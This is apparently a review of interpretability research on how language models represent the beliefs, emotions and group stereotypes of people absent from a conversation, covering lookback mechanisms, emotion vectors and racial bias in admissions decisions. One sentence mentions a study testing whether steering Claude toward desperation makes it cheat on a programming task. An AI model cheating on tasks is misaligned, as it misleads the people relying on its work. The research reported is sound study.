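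Without steering, Mistral did worse than guessing on false beliefs, because it tended to answer with the facts. Steering it towards the character's view alone changed nothing, possibly because the signal for the facts was too strong. Steering it along the direction that separated the character's view from the facts doubled its accuracy on false beliefs.

Steering seems to have improved DeepSeek's results on false beliefs mostly by pushing it towards treating characters as mistaken, whatever they had seen. A model that gives the same answer whether or not Noor saw the swap will get exactly one of the two versions right. By subtraction, Mistral got exactly one version right for 66% of stories before steering and 35% after, so it became better at telling the versions apart. For DeepSeek, the share rose from 46% to 61%.

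Zhu and colleagues also traced which words of a story most influenced the effective directions in Mistral. These words described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it, which is the information a person would need to work out the character's belief. The directions also had some effect on other tasks. When Mistral had to infer a belief from a character's behaviour, directions from the original task raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 0.22 to 0.38 but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 0.91 to 0.73.

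The same method works on video models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses short films of two figures moving between three rooms, where a closed door hides what happens behind it. Probes on many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, from the middle layers onwards, could distinguish what a figure believed from what a viewer of the whole scene would know.

All of these probes use the activation taken after the model has processed a full story and a statement about it. They show that the model has information about Noor's view by that point, but not how the model computed it.

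### Address, pointer and payload

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, reconstructed the steps in between. They found that the models they studied repeatedly used one operation, the lookback. In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information, such as "first person mentioned", to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits beside the payload, which is the information the model will retrieve. The model later uses the copy at the second token, called the pointer, to find the matching address and retrieve the payload.

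An attention head uses the pointer as the query and the address as the key. The two match because they come from the same source, so the head copies the payload to the later token. Models retrieve traits in the same way, whether by position, by name or by pointer.

A model processes text from left to right, so it doesn't have the user's question while processing the text that comes before it. Working out the answer to every possible question about Ana in advance would be wasteful. With lookbacks, the model can label information as it goes and retrieve only what the question requires.

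### One story, layer by layer

Prakash and colleagues wrote a new set of stories, called CausalToM, so that they could change one detail at a time while keeping the rest coherent. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Bob or Carla believes a container holds. It also states that characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or could observe, and that otherwise the answer is "unknown".

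The researchers tested 15 models and kept the three that scored above 80% both with and without information about who could see whom: Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. Each patching experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so the results describe only how these models succeed.

Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, patching located the following steps:

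| Layers | Token | Information there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | the people and containers in the story | each one's place in the order of mention |
| 33–38 | "beer" | address: first person, first container; payload: first drink |
| up to 34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the question, then the last token | pointer: first person, first container |
| 34–52 | the last token | pointer: first drink |
| 52–56 | the last token | the model fetches the word |
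| after 56 | the last token | "beer" |

The first lookback, called the binding lookback, takes the model from "first person, first container" to "first drink". The second, called the answer lookback, takes it from "first drink" to the word "beer". For about 20 layers between the two lookbacks, the last token encodes the answer as "first drink" but not yet as "beer". These order labels are the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues had found in lists of objects and people.

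The evidence for the answer lookback comes from copying activations between two prompts. In the original prompt, the story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the question is about Carla's cup, which contains coffee. In the other prompt, Carla and her cup come first, and the cup contains tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of this second prompt into the original. Between layers 34 and 52, this made the model answer "beer", which neither prompt would produce by itself. At those layers, the activation carried only "first drink", and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activation carried the word itself.

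For the binding lookback, the second prompt had the same two story sentences in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the activation at "beer" in the prompt where it came first with the activation at "beer" from the prompt where it came second, and did the reverse for "coffee". This changed only the information about order, since the words at those positions stayed the same. Between layers 33 and 38, the swap made the model answer with the other drink.

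Changing the order labels at the people and containers had no effect unless the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, as the lookback theory predicts. The address and the pointer are both copies of the same label, so if the label changes before the model copies it, they still match. Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange of binding tags had left the answers intact for the same reason. Holding the activations at the drinks fixed froze the address, so only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink when the researchers patched layers 20 to 34.

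These patches replaced whole activations, which could carry other information along. The researchers therefore repeated the main ones with only a small set of directions:

*h*(new) = *P* *h*(second prompt) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(original),

where *P* keeps the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. The answer changed in the same way, so the order labels take up only a small part of each activation.

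The model answers the question using the two lookbacks, neither of which is specific to belief. In these stories, Bob believes the bottle contains whatever he put in it, so a model that links each person and container to a drink will always be right. If the question is about Bob and the cup, no drink has that pair of labels, so the answer is "unknown". Up to this point, the model is doing the same thing as when it matches Bea with "patient".

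### When one person can see the other

When people can observe each other, their beliefs no longer depend only on their own actions. In a second set of stories, Prakash and colleagues added that Bob could observe Carla's actions but Carla could not observe his. Bob now knows the cup contains coffee, although he never touched it, while Carla still doesn't know about the beer.

The proposed mechanism for this step is a third lookback. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer. The model then uses the pointer to find the address and retrieve information about the person observed.

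The researchers tested the idea by changing whether one character could see the other, which should change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching only the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone at layers 24 to 31, where the information seemed to have disappeared. But patching both places at once changed the answer at every layer from 10 onwards. The model is apparently combining the pointer and the address between layers 24 and 31, so replacing only one of them leaves a mismatch.

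The payload's contents are less certain. When the researchers blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier parts of the story, the model's answers got worse, even when they did this at layers where the model had already identified the two people. They speculate that the payload is the order label of the person observed, which would let the model look up that person's drink.

The model might track Ana's beliefs through similar steps. If the user writes "Ana was there when the buyers came", that would serve as the visibility sentence, and the model would retrieve the sale when asked what Ana thinks. If the user writes that Ana was abroad, the model should not retrieve the sale.

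### How far the mechanism reaches

No character in CausalToM holds a false belief. Each container is filled once, and a character who didn't see it filled has no belief about its contents. The main experiments therefore concern knowledge and ignorance, which are easier to tell apart than a false belief and the truth.

Prakash and colleagues used BigToM to study false beliefs. They describe the results as preliminary because its stories don't allow all the same edits. Llama-3-70B again seemed to use lookbacks at similar layers. A pointer to the answer appeared at layers 33 to 51, and the answer itself appeared after layer 59. When the researchers patched the information about whether the character had noticed the change, the model switched between the true and the false answer.

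However, the directions that carried this information in BigToM differed significantly from those in CausalToM. The model seems to use the same kind of procedure with different vectors, so the directions for beliefs about bottles may not reveal what Ana thinks about a piano.

The number of people also matters. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models still handled the task when no character could see another, but none consistently solved the version that specified who could see whom. These open models would not be reliable for a family of three siblings who know different parts of a story.

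*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto et al., 2024) concluded that changes to a prompt's wording can also easily disrupt a model's representation of other people's beliefs. In earlier behavioural tests, small changes to a familiar false-belief story could make a model fail, although researchers disagree about how much such tests prove.

Models seem to have a reusable way of linking people to information, which they apply to beliefs with varying success. The evidence so far fits this description better than it fits a general ability to track beliefs, which should still work when the topic or phrasing changes or a third character is added.

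### Does theory of mind have its own machinery?

Brain imaging researchers look for theory-of-mind regions by comparing stories about a person with an outdated belief to stories about an object with outdated information, such as an old photograph. Both kinds require the reader to keep an earlier state apart from the present one, but only the first involves a mind. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used the same comparison on language models. They asked whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker means from context, as with irony or hints. If it does, models may have something like a general "social world model" rather than separate skills.

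In behavioural tests of 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tasks (*r* = 0.68). Better models tend to be better at everything, so two general language benchmarks served as controls. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than these benchmarks did.

For the internal test, the researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items modelled on those from brain studies. In one pair, the story about minds has Tom leave his keys in a bowl and Mia move them to a drawer. In the control story, a transit agency changes a bus route's departure time after printing the schedule. The model has to say where Tom will look and what the printed schedule shows. The researchers measured every unit (each number in a layer's output) and selected at most 1% of them, choosing those whose activity differed most reliably between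 the two kinds of story. They set these units to zero and tested the model again. As a control, they set to zero the same number of units whose activity did not differ significantly.

Averaged over 20 models and eight ways of selecting units, the results were as follows (the numbers are differences on the scale of the statistical model, with 95% intervals in parentheses):

| Comparison | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
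|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with the intact model | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) |
| Extra loss compared with removing control units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

Removing theory-of-mind units hurt both abilities more than removing control units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence for shared machinery. The second row supports their caution. By subtraction, removing control units, which have no preference for stories about minds, did roughly three quarters as much damage, so the specific contribution of the theory-of-mind units is real but small.

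It is also unclear whether that contribution is social. Removing the units didn't reliably affect the general language benchmarks, but the loss on pragmatic tasks wasn't reliably larger than the loss on those benchmarks. In additional tests, some of the ablations affected entity tracking (following which object is where) about as much as theory of mind. This agrees with the work on lookbacks, in which models track beliefs using the same kind of binding they use for facts about objects.

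Disabling units clearly did more damage than disabling control units only when the units were selected with stories about false beliefs or economic games. Stories about irony and deceit should have been the best match for pragmatic reasoning, but they did not have the expected effect, which the researchers call puzzling. All the material was in English, and nobody has tested the new stories on people in a brain scanner. The method can show that a group of units matters, but unlike patching, it can't show what those units compute or whose belief they encode.

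### What current models do

Leading models now pass the simplest form of the false-belief test. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) asked six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, what a character with an outdated belief thought was in a container. They answered correctly 99.7% of the time without first reasoning in writing. But such stories are common in the training data, so he also designed a game in which the model has to act on another player's belief instead of reporting it.

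The model and a teammate play against two opponents. In one scenario, the teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room, after which an opponent moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The teammate will have to say what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns one point. The model can tell a player something or ask a question, either of which subtracts half a point, or it can pass, which subtracts nothing. Here it should tell the teammate about the ball. If the teammate already has the right answer, the model should pass.

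Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a game that requires tracking what other players know. Ten people also played, but only to check that the game was clear and playable. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while some newer ones matched the human participants. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. The newest series he names are Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which all now have successors.

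In control experiments on models with at least partial success, the average score without reasoning was 64.3% when the model had to distinguish a teammate's true belief from a false one. The score rose to 97.4% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. So the models could follow the rules and choose the right action, but had difficulty working out the beliefs in a form they could act on. Their most common mistake was telling the teammate what was in the container when the teammate already knew. An assistant that makes the same mistake might advise the user to tell Ana about the sale when the user's story implies that she already knows.

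Models that succeeded without reasoning scored consistently lower when the characters' knowledge or beliefs changed more times, but not when there were simply more events. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the models were tracking beliefs rather than being confused by longer texts.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs in competition using an inspection game. In each round, the player, an employee, decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human participants. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but it matched the humans when the prompt asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

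DeepSeek and Gemini also earned more with that prompt, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. A player can therefore do better in a social task without having a better model of the other party. For this reason, Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of the players' strategies, though this still meant inferring the players' reasoning from their choices alone.

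Neither study looked at activations. A model that has written in its reasoning that Ana was away during the sale can work out her belief from that text, so the lookbacks in Llama-3-70B may explain only part of how modern assistants track beliefs.

### When the narrator is the user

Studies of model internals show that, in three open models, information about who in a story could see what affects the model's answer through steps that researchers can locate and change. On these stories, then, the models don't just name whatever the text mentions most often or most recently. Users' messages also describe people, so the same steps could well operate there.

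But the stories specify who was in the room and who saw the swap, which users tend to leave out. The words that give these details had the most influence on Zhu and colleagues' belief directions. A user might write only "I sold the piano in March" and "Ana is coming home for it". Whether Ana knows about the sale then depends on how close the sisters are, whether Bea would have told her and whether anyone posted a photograph. CausalToM also instructs the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no information. An assistant usually gets no such instruction and may guess.

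Sometimes the user reports the belief outright, as in "Ana still thinks the piano is in storage". This makes the task easier because the model doesn't have to infer Ana's belief from what she saw, but it also makes the answer depend entirely on the user. The narrator of a test story is reliable by design, and researchers label every statement by comparing it with the facts of the story. In a conversation, the model has to distinguish at least three things: where the piano is, where Ana thinks it is, and where the user thinks Ana thinks it is. If Ana has already found out that the piano isn't in storage, a model that perfectly tracks the beliefs described in the user's message will still answer "storage".

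The beliefs in these tasks also differ in content from those users ask about. Bottles, pitchers and keys have one location or one filling, so a belief about them is either right or wrong. Users more often ask whether their partner thinks they were unfair, or whether their manager thinks they are looking for another job. Ackerman's tasks, like CausalToM, cover only what people know or believe about simple facts, and he leaves open whether his findings extend to desires, intentions or emotions.

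A closer test would give the model a reason to doubt the user. For example, the user could insist that Ana knows nothing, then paste in a message from Ana that names the buyer. The experiments on probes and lookbacks include no such conflict, so they can't show whether a model would keep what the user says Ana believes separate from what her message suggests she believes.

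## How the emotions of absent people are represented

Researchers have less to check against when they study emotions than when they study false beliefs. A false belief conflicts with a fact, so a test story about one has a right answer. If a user writes that Ana is angry about the piano, however, nothing else in the message has to confirm or contradict it. Users also often leave the emotion out and report only that Ana hung up on them, or that she heard about the sale from the buyer. When the user names the anger, a model only has to keep track of who is angry. Otherwise it has to infer the feeling from Ana's behaviour or circumstances.

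The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). In this study, Anthropic looked for representations of emotion in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the leading commercial models. Much of the study concerns Claude's own conduct, such as whether steering it towards desperation makes it more likely to cheat on a programming task. But the emotion vectors come from stories about other people, and several experiments examined whose emotion they encode.

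### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. Claude was not allowed to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue and circumstances. In one story about desperation, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console and headphones to a pawn shop.

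The researchers then recorded the model's residual stream on every story and averaged it over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for anger is a difference of two averages:

*v*(angry) = average over the angry stories − average over all emotions.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, but some of what remained still had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on dialogues without emotional content, found the main directions in which these varied, and removed those directions from every vector. Projecting a token's activation onto *v*(angry) then works like a probe, with a high value indicating anger. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

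The vectors also worked on new text that didn't name an emotion. When a user wrote that a coworker had taken credit for the user's work for months and had just been promoted for it, the "angry" vector became active.

### What an active vector means

An emotion vector can be active even if nobody in the text feels that emotion. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a life-threatening dose, and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active on the user's words than it was when the dose was safe. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation, since the user is clearly not terrified. Similarly, if a user writes that Ana is thrilled because she has put her savings into a friend's cryptocurrency, a "worried" vector could be active at Ana's name.

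The readings also depend on which token is measured. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, such as a user who is relaxed about chest pains. They compared the vectors at the end of the user's message with those at the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were barely correlated (*r* = 0.11), and the later one predicted the emotional tone of the reply much better than the earlier one (*r* = 0.87 against 0.59). A reading taken just before the reply would therefore mostly reflect the tone the model was about to take with the user, rather than Ana's anger.

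The study describes these representations as local. They encode the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming words rather than continuously tracking how any one person feels. To use Ana's anger three sentences later, the model would have to retrieve it.

### When Ana's name comes up again

The test used 16 scenarios in which person A feels one emotion and person B another, followed by a statement that mentions both people again. A scenario might read: "Ana is angry but Bea is calm. I'm ringing Ana tonight and meeting Bea on Friday."

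At the word "angry", the "angry" vector is active from the early layers onwards, because the word itself signals the emotion. At the second "Ana", the "angry" vector is low in the early layers and rises in later ones, while the "calm" vector stays low. At the second "Bea", the "calm" vector rises and the "angry" vector stays low. The same happens when the second mention is a pronoun, such as "her" referring to a calm friend.

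If the model had represented only that the text contains anger and calm, both vectors should have risen at both names. The pattern also fits the lookbacks that other researchers found for traits and beliefs, since the model seems to retrieve the emotion when the person becomes relevant again.

However, every emotion was stated outright in the text, so the test shows only that the model can retrieve a named emotion for the right person, not that it can infer one. There is separate evidence that models infer emotions. The vectors come from stories in which the emotion is never named, and Sofroniew and colleagues cite Tak and colleagues, who found linear representations of the emotions models infer for characters. The 16 scenarios don't test the two abilities together. A scenario that did would include only actions, such as Ana hanging up and Bea offering to make lunch, and the "angry" vector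 would still have to rise only at the second "Ana".

The person test was also only a measurement, and the researchers didn't alter the anger representation at Ana's name to see whether the model would then describe her differently. A low reading at Bea's name for Ana's anger doesn't prove that the anger isn't represented there, because this kind of vector could miss information in something like Bogdan and Lindsey's prior-entity slot.

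### The present speaker and the other speaker

For a second set of vectors, a model wrote dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each speaker had to convey a randomly chosen emotion without naming it. The researchers could then compute four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was (the human's or the assistant's) and whose turn it was.

The vectors grouped by role (present speaker or other speaker) rather than by character (human or assistant). This is evidence against the model having one direction for "the human is angry" and another for "the assistant is angry". The vector for the human's anger while the human speaks closely resembled the one for the assistant's anger while the assistant speaks. The two vectors for the anger of whoever was not speaking also resembled each other. The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly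 orthogonal, so a reading on one gives almost no information about the other. Both sets still organised the 171 emotions in much the same way, with similar emotions close together.

Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and presenting the dialogues as stories told by the assistant hardly changed the vectors, so the model appears to use the same two sets of vectors for any pair of speakers.

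The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors also had different effects when used for steering. After the greeting "Hi, Claude", adding the present-speaker vector for fear made Claude write as if it were afraid. Adding the other-speaker vector for fear made it offer reassurance ("You're safe"), and the one for anger made it apologise. Some vectors had less clear effects. For example, the other-speaker vector for surprise made Claude write a welcome to a luxury car dealership.

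The geometry also suggests that other-speaker vectors partly encode a reaction to that speaker's emotion. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". For a nervous other speaker, they were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". These similarities are modest, at most about 0.36 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They could also result from how the dialogues were generated, since the model that wrote the dialogues may have been more convincing when the two assigned emotions went naturally together.

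### Why Ana is not the "other speaker"

The other-speaker vectors represent the emotions of the other participant in the conversation, who is the assistant when the user is writing and the user when the assistant replies. Ana never has a turn, so she is never the other speaker, and the vectors are not a general representation of other people's emotions.

The other speaker's emotion is evident from their own words in the conversation. Ana is absent, so the model learns of her emotion through the user's description, which is mixed with the user's feelings about her. The appropriate reaction also differs, because an assistant might reasonably apologise to an angry user, but if Ana is angry, the user needs advice about her.

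The original story vectors may be a better guide to how the model represents Ana, because they come from text about characters and were used in the person test. They resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones. If the same holds for real messages, then when the model processes Ana's name, it would encode her anger in roughly the direction it uses for the user's own anger. A monitor that scanned the user's message with these vectors could then report that the user is angry when only Ana is. To avoid this error, the monitor would have to identify whom each passage is about. The study did not test this with a third person whom two speakers discuss.

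### The search for a lasting emotional state

Because the vectors were local, the researchers also looked for a probe that would detect a character's emotion at every token of their speech, even when the emotion wasn't relevant at that moment. They had a model generate scenarios that began by stating how speaker A felt, then trained one classifier to identify A's emotion from the activations during A's turns. With 15 possible emotions, chance accuracy was 6.7%. They kept a tenth of the data for testing.

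| What speaker A does | Accuracy for A's emotion |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different one | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses another person's emotion | 82.6% |

The classifier in the last row had to identify the speaker's hidden emotion, so its result isn't evidence about absent people. Suppose Ana is desperate about money and tells Bea how delighted their cousin is with his new job. The correct answer is "desperate", the emotion Ana doesn't mention. The instructions for these dialogues also specified the absent person's emotion, so researchers could train a second classifier to identify it.

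The high scores could also be explained without a lasting state. In four of the five conditions, the model that wrote A's words had information about A's real emotion and may have left traces of it in the text. For the neutral topics, the researchers attached a new introduction to existing dialogues, which made such traces much less likely. Accuracy was about half as high but still well above chance, so some information from the introduction does seem to reach the later tokens.

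The classifier then failed a harder test on a large collection of natural documents. The passages that activated it most did so very weakly and had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that if a lasting, character-specific state exists, the model may encode it nonlinearly or hold it implicitly in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can recall it.

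The search did find one kind of representation that could matter for absent people. The researchers derived vectors from dialogues in which a speaker conceals an emotion, and these turned out to encode the concealment itself. The vector for concealed anger became active when people who had reason to be angry said things like "I am not angry", and steering with it made characters deny their anger. Users often report such denials, as in "Ana says she's fine about the piano". The model might represent Ana's denial differently from real calm, but the experiments used speakers who were present.

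There is also evidence that a model can keep a running record of emotion that isn't tied to any particular person. *Meandering on Manifolds*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tracked Llama 3.1 8B through short stories. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model to rate six emotions "in the story thus far" from 0 to 10. They also recorded the activation at the end of each sentence without asking anything, and these activations traced a path along a curved surface that reflected the story's changing mood. But the scores describe the story as a whole, so if Ana is furious and Bea is relieved, they can't show which woman feels which emotion.

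### Emotion stored in keys and values

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides evidence that keys and values can carry emotional information that isn't in the words. The paper studies valence, the positive or negative quality of an emotion. A model writes several short passages about its visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then run the text through the model again, adding a valence vector only while it processes the passages about one zone. This changes the stored keys and values but not the words. They then stop adding the vector and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

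In five of seven open models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely. When the researchers tried to separate the contributions of keys and values, they found no consistent pattern.

The researchers also rewrote the passages so that a woman called Maya visited the zones. Steering Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had; the ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. It also affected the model's prediction of Sam's choice, though Sam had never been to either zone. So the valence seems to have attached mainly to the place and influenced predictions for everyone. The person still mattered a little, because when the model and Maya both visited the zones in one conversation, steering her visits changed its prediction of her choice more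 than steering its own visits did.

The experiment shows that emotional information can persist in the keys and values and influence later answers without being bound to the right person. If ordinary emotions behaved the same way, a model that read about Ana's miserable evening at a restaurant might expect Bea to avoid the place too. The experiment doesn't show whether they do, because the valence was injected artificially and the passages gave no reason for it.

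### Replications and criticism

Studies of open models have reproduced the general organisation of the emotion vectors. In Claude, the main direction along which the vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated another 205,200 stories and found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports 0.76 and 0.83 for two smaller models.

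Some of this organisation doesn't depend on understanding a story. In Gemma, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes the context. He also examined the natural text that activated each emotion vector most strongly, and found that at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that don't express a concept. When a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A single high reading near Ana's name is therefore weak evidence about what she feels, and researchers need a comparison such as the one between her emotion and Bea's.

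Hollowell's replication covers the geometry of the vectors and their activity on text, but not the tests with two people or two speakers. The evidence that the representation of a person's emotion becomes active again when their name reappears still comes mainly from 16 scenarios in one commercial model, whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that linear probes and steering may miss nonlinear or distributed mechanisms. Choi and Weber's *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) is among the papers that have begun to examine how nonlinear emotion representations are. *Functional Emotion Without Character* adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, so an active "afraid" vector doesn't mean the model itself is afraid. This is an objection to claims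 about Claude's own emotions, but representing absent people depends on the ability to attribute fear to someone else. A well-organised set of 171 vectors can't show whether a model attributes that fear to the right person.

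## How groups and group membership are represented

Users also mention groups. Suppose Ana sings in a choir whose committee wants to borrow the piano, and the user asks how to tell the committee that it's gone. The model may use its associations with choirs or committees, which would be a representation of a group. It may also predict that Ana will behave like a typical choir member, which would be a representation of a person as a member of a group. The user might also ask the model to play the committee's chair to rehearse the conversation. Activations recorded during that role-play concern the character whose lines the model is writing, so they needn't match the ones it computes for a chair whom the user only describes.

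### Warmth and competence

Several studies of stereotypes in language models use the stereotype content model, a theory that the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. It places every group on two scales, warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly and trustworthy people think a group is, and competence is how capable they think it is of acting on its intentions. According to the theory, people see a group as less warm if they think it competes with them, and as more competent if they think it has high status. They tend to rate their own group high on both scales and many other groups high on only one, so a stereotype can be partly positive.

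*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for their "default impression" of people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions. The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each group from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits, such as friendliness, and four competence traits, such as ambition. The correlation between warmth and competence scores across regions ranged from -0.56 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to -0.16 in GPT-5.4, and was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4. So most models tended to give lower warmth scores to people from regions they scored higher on competence, which resembles the mixed stereotypes that psychologists find in people.

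The models also ranked the regions similarly, with an average correlation between two models' rankings of 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth. Competence scores rose with a region's economic output (an average correlation of 0.81 over the 31 mainland regions), while warmth scores fell slightly (-0.33).

Asking a model for a default impression invites a stereotype, and the model could report a common prejudice without acting on it. So the researchers also had the models choose between two candidates who differed only in their home region, in nine tasks from education, work and personal relationships. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, the model chose candidates from one region in all of their comparisons and candidates from another region in none. But the models had to choose someone, so even a slight but consistent preference could produce this result. A chatbot allowed to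 call the candidates equal might well do so.

### Predicting what a group will say

A user may want a model to predict what members of a group will think, as well as describe what they are like. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied such predictions using abstract art and inkblots, which have no agreed meaning. Some participants described in a few words what they saw, and others predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or introverts, would see. GPT-4o mini and a Llama 3.2 model did both tasks. When describing what they saw, the models answered as a member of the group ("You are a…").

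A classifier then had to tell from the words alone which of two groups an answer belonged to. It would be right about 50% of the time if the groups' answers didn't differ. With GPT-4o mini as the classifier, its accuracy was:

| Pair of groups | People's own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini in character | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, Democrats | 49.3% | 65.0% | 50.5% | 90.4% |
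| Women, men | 53.8% | 74.8% | 50.9% | 84.9% |
| Extroverts, introverts | 60.0% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 99.9% |
| City, country | 50.8% | 74.9% | 55.6% | 95.4% |
| Morning, night people | 51.9% | 78.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

The groups hardly differed in what they saw. People overestimated the differences, and GPT-4o mini overestimated them much more. Llama's predictions were also easier to classify than people's for all five pairs, and both results held when Llama was the classifier. Zhao and colleagues call the human error exaggeration because it enlarged tendencies in people's real answers. They call the models' error "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted differences matched neither the real answers nor the models' own answers in character. Training the models on participants' responses did not remove this error.

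Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But if a user asks how her in-laws in the country and her friends in the city will react to a painting, a model with this weakness would predict a difference that the two groups wouldn't show.

Models sometimes refuse direct questions about groups, so *MIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them indirectly. Eight models had to assign words such as "efficient" and "inept" to one of two labels, which in the tests on race were first names such as Ethan and Kwame. A score of 1 meant that the model gave all the favourable words to the group the researchers had classed as advantaged, -1 meant the reverse, and 0 meant no bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.42 for words about sociability and -0.01 for words about competence. The standard deviation for competence was 0.93, close to the maximum possible on this scale, so most single trials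 must have scored near 1 or -1, and these opposite biases cancelled out in the average.

All three studies measure only outputs, so they can't show whether a model has a stable internal representation of each group. The activation experiments described next mostly concern individual members of groups.

### Race inferred from an applicant's name

A model may have to judge job and university applicants who are not in the conversation, which raises questions about what an assistant owes them. These cases are also convenient for research because the model's decision is a yes or no.

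*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented profiles of applicants. Each profile included a few qualifications and a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White Americans, but not the applicant's race. Gemma admitted 62% of university applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names, although the groups had the same qualifications.

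To find where Gemma encoded race, the researchers looked for a set of directions in its activations that would let them change an applicant's race and nothing else. They took two profiles with different names and qualifications, and copied the part of an activation along these directions from the first profile into the second. If this worked, Gemma would make the same decision as if the second profile had the first applicant's name. Prakash and colleagues used the same partial patching on order labels. Patching at the last token before the answer, in layer 10 of 18, gave the expected decision in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best result at the end of the name was 66%.

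The researchers then replaced this part of the activation with its average over all races, so that it no longer distinguished one applicant from another. The admission rates changed as follows:

| Names | Before | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58.00% | 59.50% |
| Black | 49.75% | 62.75% |
| Latino | 51.75% | 61.75% |
| White | 62.00% | 57.50% |

A bias score measures how much the decision varies with race when the qualifications stay the same, from 0 (not at all) to 50. Averaging reduced Gemma's score by 57% for university admissions, from 13.54 to 5.75, and by 38% for hiring. In Llama it reduced the score by 32% for admissions but didn't work for hiring. Instructions did worse than averaging, and when the prompt told Gemma not to discriminate, its score for hiring rose from 8.55 to 20.34.

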